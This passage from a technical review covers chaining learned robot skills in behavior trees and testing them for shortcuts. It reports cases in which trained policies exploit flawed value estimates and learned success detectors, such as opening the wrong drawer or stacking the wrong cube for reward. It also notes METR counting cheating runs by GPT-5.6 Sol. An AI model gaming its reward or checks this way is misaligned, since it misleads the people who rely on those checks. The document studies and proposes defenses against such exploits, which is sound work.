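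However, their measure of closeness covers only the positions of the arm and hand, so a hand in the right posture would count as a good handover even if it held the cube badly. Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that methods that push a skill's end states toward the next skill's usual starting states optimize for similarity, but the next skill may still often fail from a similar state.

### The last skill and the missing requirements

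Place is the last skill in the warehouse tree, so no later value function can improve its reward. Liu and colleagues give the last skill a reward of 1 for success. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) also uses the task's own reward for the last skill. The designer still has to write a good success condition for that skill.

A fault in that condition can also spread to earlier skills through the values. Suppose, as an invented example, that Place has learned to drop jars, and that it needs 10 steps if Move arrives with the arm raised and 40 if it arrives with the arm low. With a reward of 1 for Item Placed and a discount factor of 0.99, the value of Place is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, with the arm raised and about 0.67 with it low. Move therefore learns to arrive with the arm raised, which sets up the drop. The theorem guarantees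 only that the combined policy is the best one for the whole task as the reward defines it.

Kartašev and Ögren mention a robot that may hit something or frighten a person as it hurries through a building. If the next skill's reward penalizes collisions, its value function will be lower for high-speed states, and the robot will learn to slow down. Frightening a person has no such effect unless some skill's reward penalizes it too.

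Adding another skill after Place would help with some faults. If the robot later has to pick the jar up again, a fallen jar lowers the value of that skill, so training favors a Place that leaves the jar upright. Training would still not penalize Place for a cracked jar that is just as easy to pick up.

### When the value estimate is wrong

The theorem uses exact values, whereas in practice a network estimates them. Suppose Grasp can use a central grip, from which Move succeeds 80% of the time, or a corner grip, from which it succeeds 10% of the time. If the network was trained on few corner grips and estimates their value at 0.95, Grasp gets more reward for learning the corner grip. Training steers Grasp toward such errors because reaching a state with an inflated value increases the reward.

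The later skill's own value network is a risky choice because it is accurate for the states in which that skill usually starts, but the earlier skill may finish in others. Liu and colleagues decided against it for this reason and trained a separate predictor on the earlier skill's end states. They kept the learned corrections small so that training wouldn't take the robot far from the states the predictor had seen.

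*ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, found that a value network trained without examples of human behavior overrated states in which the robot had wiped only part of the writing off a board. If an earlier skill received these values as its final reward, it could learn to stop with the board only partly clean.

The clearest evidence that robots exploit learned estimates comes from reward models, which score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points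 and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer, barely better than chance. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, which raised the overall figure. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above them, so training made it more common. The effect carried over to a real arm, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after this training.

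A value function that rewards handovers could have the same weakness. The predictor for the wrench's handover from grasping to insertion was correct in about 86% of held-out cases, compared with 74% for always predicting success. A predictor with that average accuracy can still consistently overrate one kind of bad grip. The large gain in full-task success suggests that this was not a serious problem in that experiment.

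### More than one successor

A skill trained for one successor may suit another less well. In the example with the doors, suppose the next room also contains an object B, 2 steps from the lower door and 11 from the upper one. (These distances are invented.) A skill trained for A uses the upper door even if that door is 8 steps farther away. If the agent then has to go to B, the trip takes 17 steps longer than with a skill that takes the nearest door.

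Kartašev and Ögren suggest two solutions. If the agent's next destination is known, the designer can include it in the state, and the skill can learn the right door for each object. Otherwise, the final reward can be an average over the possible successors, weighted by how often each one follows. With a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B, the average remaining distance is 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.7 steps from the lower door and 8.3 from the upper one. The skill then uses the lower door even if this adds up to 3.6 steps, compared with 9 if B were certain. This works best on average but is a compromise for either object alone.

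Dietterich preferred recursive optimality partly because a skill that depends only on its own reward is easier to share between tasks. A skill trained on its successor's value may need retraining whenever the successor changes. *STAP* (2022) trains skills independently and coordinates them when the robot plans a task. It predicts the result of each skill and chooses the skills' parameters, such as where to grip, to maximize the product of their estimated chances of success. The robot has to know the sequence of skills in advance and predict their effects accurately. *SPIN* (2025) instead gives each skill a connector, an extra movement that takes the robot to a state where the skill can start. In a behavior tree, a connector could be a separate leaf, which would need its own success condition.

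Nouri and colleagues tested one form of reuse by keeping their skills for reaching, grasping and lifting unchanged and training a new Place skill to stack the cube on another. Place succeeded in 83.6% of the 385 episodes that reached it, and the whole task succeeded in 71.6% of all episodes. Only the new skill had to adapt, because it trained on the states in which the old ones finished. Using the old skills after different predecessors or in a different order remains untested, and Nouri and colleagues expect it may require retraining or learned transitions.

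## Testing a trained skill before relying on it

A success rate based on the same condition as the reward can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut satisfies that condition. To find out whether Place puts jars down properly, a designer has to measure something other than that condition and run the skill in situations where a shortcut and a proper placement lead to different results.

The procedure proposed below combines lessons from the behavior tree experiments with tests of robot policies that run without trees. No published experiment has tried the whole procedure. The examples with Place are invented, and calculations without a named source are not from the papers. The early steps only need extra records from ordinary test runs, while the later ones need new runs.

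### Decide how to score a shortcut

Suppose Place makes 100 test deliveries. It sets the jar down properly in 60, drops it without breaking it in 30, and misses the target in 10. The success rate is 90% if drops count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 86% if the designer excludes them. The designer has to decide how to count drops before the test, because someone who decides after seeing the results can choose the success rate.

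METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, which is its standard rule, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

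Counting shortcuts as failures is the safer default for a robot skill too, as long as the designer also reports how many there were. Discarding them can distort the test. If Place drops jars mainly on crowded shelves, discarding the drops removes most of the crowded-shelf trials from the results.

### Measure what the reward left out

The designer lists the parts of the intended outcome that no condition covers and measures each one during the test. For Place, the designer could check for cracks in the jar and measure the force of the landing, the positions of the neighboring items, and the jar's position a minute later. These measurements have to stay out of the reward. If the landing force affects the reward, Place may learn to exploit the force sensor, and the designer will need another way to check for hard landings.

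The choice of sensor matters. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot that judged its own success from its joint readings. Bedi kept 500 runs of each of two tasks that the robot had marked as successes. According to the simulator, 47.6% of the cube transfers and 31.8% of the peg insertions had actually failed. Bedi then trained programs to find these false successes:

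| Data used | False cube transfers found | False peg insertions found |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speeds | 97% | 65% |
| Final camera image | 99% | 94% |

Joint speeds would probably work less well on a real robot, because the differences were about one part in a thousand and the simulation had no sensor noise. The robot followed a script and had not trained against its own check, so these were ordinary errors, not learned shortcuts. But they show how many failures a weak check can count as successes, and why the test should use a different kind of sensor.

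### Watch successful runs

Measurements cover only the problems that someone thought of, so the designer should also watch recordings, especially of successes, since these include any shortcuts that pass the check. If 10% of successes use a shortcut, a random sample of 30 successes has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 26%. If the checker uses a camera, the recordings should come from a different angle, because a fake grasp may look real from the checker's viewpoint.

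*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends describing common and surprising failures in words, with their frequency and with images or video. Surprising successes should be described the same way. In one of its examples, one of six policies trained on identical data missed a bowl nine times, while three others never did. The recordings therefore have to show the exact policy the robot will use.

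### Count violations of each condition

The designer records how often each condition in the tree was violated while the skill was in control and how long the repair took. An overall success rate can hide these violations, and would have hidden the constrained warehouse robot's frequent violations of Safe. Counting how often the postcondition became true in each episode also helps. If Item Placed becomes true four times during one delivery, Place may be tossing the item.

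In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods for judging robot behavior. They report that across benchmarks with a separate safety check, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

A skill can also cause side effects in successful runs, which a test that examines only failures will miss. In the drawer experiment described earlier, Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-drawer failure only if the robot failed to open the requested drawer. When the robot trained on Robometer, the share of all runs in which the wrong drawer opened rose by 15.7 percentage points. About 4.8 points of that rise came from runs that counted as successes. Even training on the simulator's record of success raised the share by 5.0 points, though this was barely outside the margin of error.

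### Replace the next skill

A skill trained alongside its successor may end in states that only that successor can handle. The designer can test for this by replacing the successor with a hand-written skill or one from another training run. In the box-pushing experiment, a learned pusher handled fast arrivals that made a hand-written one fail, so a test with only the learned pusher would have missed most of the problem.

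The designer can also check whether a skill relies on repairs by turning off the repairing skill. For Place, this means ending the run as soon as Grasp would have to pick up an item that Place let go of. If Place nearly always succeeds when Grasp can pick the item up again, but in only 20% of runs when it can't, Place has probably learned to toss the item until it stays.

### Forbid the suspected shortcut

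If the recordings suggest that Place drops jars, the designer can block any release more than 2 cm above the shelf and repeat the test. Place has another method if the success rate barely changes, but it may have learned only the drop if the rate falls sharply.

A policy that wasn't using a shortcut may also collapse, because blocking an action can take it into states that weren't in its training. To check for this, the designer can block a harmless action that the policy takes about as often and compare the results. The designer should also block one thing at a time. The masks added to the trained warehouse skills blocked many actions at once, so the drop in success doesn't show which of them the skills depended on.

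### Disturb the state after success

As soon as Item Placed becomes true, the designer changes something and watches both the item and the tree:

| Disturbance | Sign of a problem | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wait ten seconds | Item Placed becomes false | The item was still moving or was unstable |
| Bump the shelf lightly | The item falls | Place left it too close to the edge |
| Take the item away | The tree still reports success | A node with memory, or a checker that uses an old reading |
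| Hide the item from the camera | The camera-based check still succeeds | The checker responds to something other than the item |

Some bumps would also topple a well-placed jar, so the designer should try the same bump on jars that a person has placed.

### Why a checker's earlier accuracy says little

A designer might hope to skip some of these steps because the checker did well on recorded attempts. Suppose it passes every genuine success and 2% of failures. If p is the share of attempts that genuinely succeed, the share of passes that are false is

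0.02 × (1 − p) / (p + 0.02 × (1 − p)).

| Genuine successes among all attempts | False passes among all passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |

The same checker is therefore much less reliable early in training, when most attempts fail.

Training can make this worse by changing which failures occur. Suppose the 2% of failures that the checker passes are all jars lying on their side at the target. If Place learns to lay every jar on its side, the checker will pass every attempt, though all of them failed. The checker still scores 99% on the old recordings, half of which were successes, because neither the recordings nor the checker has changed.

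Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, measured how much a vision-language model's accuracy can depend on the states a policy visits. They asked the model whether a simulated robot had closed a faucet. It was right about every image in which the arm was close to where an expert's would be. When the arm was in an unusual position, the model recognized 20% of successes and 80% of failures. It therefore judged 20% of both to be successes, so its answer gave no information about whether the faucet was closed. This was a single task, but reinforcement learning often produces such positions.

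### Robots that exploited learned success detectors

Several experiments from 2026 trained robots against detectors of this kind. The detectors did the same job as a postcondition, although none of the experiments used behavior trees.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure. They trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task, using a vision-language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Over five training runs, the reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

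In another task, picking up a can and placing it, the same kind of detector passed 26.1% of the unfinished clips from three expert demonstrations. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the detector's instructions until it made fewer errors on these clips. The false passes fell to zero, but the detector now rejected 31.2% of the finished clips. The drop to zero is weak evidence that the detector improved, because the same clips were used to choose the instructions. The trained policies are better evidence. With the new instructions, they had more true successes in simulation, and a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot had a 20% higher success rate after about 100 episodes.

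*Robometer* (2026) compared its reward model, also called Robometer, with an earlier one, RoboReward, on a real robot arm. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes too early and reinforced the mistake. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. In a two-stage task, the reward model also determined when the robot moved on to the second stage, much as a postcondition does in a behavior tree. Success stayed at 20% with RoboReward and reached 70% with Robometer.

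The drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues showed that Robometer has the same weakness. On recorded drawer attempts, its success test passed 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a cube of nearly the same color beside it. After training on Robometer's scores, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 69% of attempts, up from 20%. When the two cubes swapped places, the same training eliminated these errors, so a test with only one arrangement could have missed the problem.

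### Detecting the exploit before and during training

Luo and colleagues predicted which arrangement would go wrong by using a simple model of training. In this model, the probability of each kind of attempt changes in proportion to

old probability × e^(score / β),

where a smaller β means stronger training. An outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average of the outcomes it competes with, even if genuine successes score higher still.

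In the drawer task, for example, Robometer's average score before training was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. If every attempt received the average score for its type and β were 0.5 (a value picked for this illustration), successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were about 27% for successes and 25% for wrong-drawer failures.

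Before training, the designer can test for a suspected failure by running the initial policy, labeling the attempts that end in that failure, scoring all attempts with the detector, and comparing the average scores. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Luo and colleagues made correct predictions in all nine cases they tried, seven of them before training. However, someone has to suspect a particular failure to label it.

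They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position, renders the scene again and scores the new images. Stacking the wrong cube then gets almost no reward. Training with these scores eliminated the wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because the robot also nudged the other drawers in successful attempts.

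During training, Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy with a panel of other checkers that it has never trained against. They calculate

the gain according to the panel / the gain according to the training checker.

If the training checker's pass rate rises from 50% to 90% while the panel's rises from 50% to 60%, the panel confirms only a quarter of the gain, a ratio of 0.25. Another recommendation is to measure the checker's error again on attempts by the final policy.

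A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. In tests by Luo and colleagues, RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, 0.95, so it would not have exposed the errors that Robometer rewarded. The panel should include at least one check of a different kind, such as a position sensor on the drawer or a person watching.

A stricter threshold is an easier remedy. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model accepted far fewer failures as successes when a "yes" counted only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8. This helps with doubtful cases, but not with a failure that scores as high as a success.

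### How many episodes are enough

If a violation has probability p in each episode, n independent episodes will contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate still plausible at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n.

| Episodes without a violation | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A rate of 0.3% may still be too high. A robot that makes 300 deliveries a day would break the condition about once a day.

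Success rates from small tests are just as uncertain. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a slightly different formula for its 95% intervals, which shows that ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The real-robot success rates of 55% for RoboReward and 85% for Robometer came from 20 trials each, and the same formula gives overlapping intervals of 34% to 74% and 64% to 95%. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials. Detecting a 20-point difference between two policies takes 57 matched pairs of trials.

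All these figures assume independent trials, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or operator or run without a break. Suppose a simulation has 20 fixed starting layouts and no randomness, and the designer runs each layout 50 times. These 1,000 episodes contain only 20 different results, so the bound is 14%, not 0.3%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that claims about new objects depend on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. A thousand clean deliveries of the same ten jars are consistent with up to 26% of other jars causing trouble, even if the ten were chosen at random.

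The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so it does not cover a new shelf, a faster forklift or a real robot. If the simulator is a learned model, the policy may have learned to exploit the model's prediction errors, as *WoVR* (2026) warns, so at least some of the test should take place outside that simulator.

### What to record, and when to test again

When accepting a skill, the designer should record:

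- the versions of the skill, the checker and the tree, including the tick rate;
- the rule for scoring shortcuts;
- the number of episodes, starting situations and objects;
- the success rate according to the checker and according to the measurements kept out of the reward;
- the violations of each condition;
- every shortcut found in the recordings, with its frequency;
- the results with the next skill replaced, the shortcut blocked and the final state disturbed.

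The following changes call for a new test, even if the skill's own code stays the same:

- retraining the skill or changing its reward;
- changing the checker, its threshold or its sensors, or training a learned condition further, since its answers can drift away from its label;
- replacing the skill that runs before or after this one;
- adding, removing or moving a condition that affects when the skill runs;
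- adding memory, retries or a time limit to a node above the skill, or changing the threshold of a parallel node;
- changing the tick rate;
- using objects or surroundings that the test did not cover.
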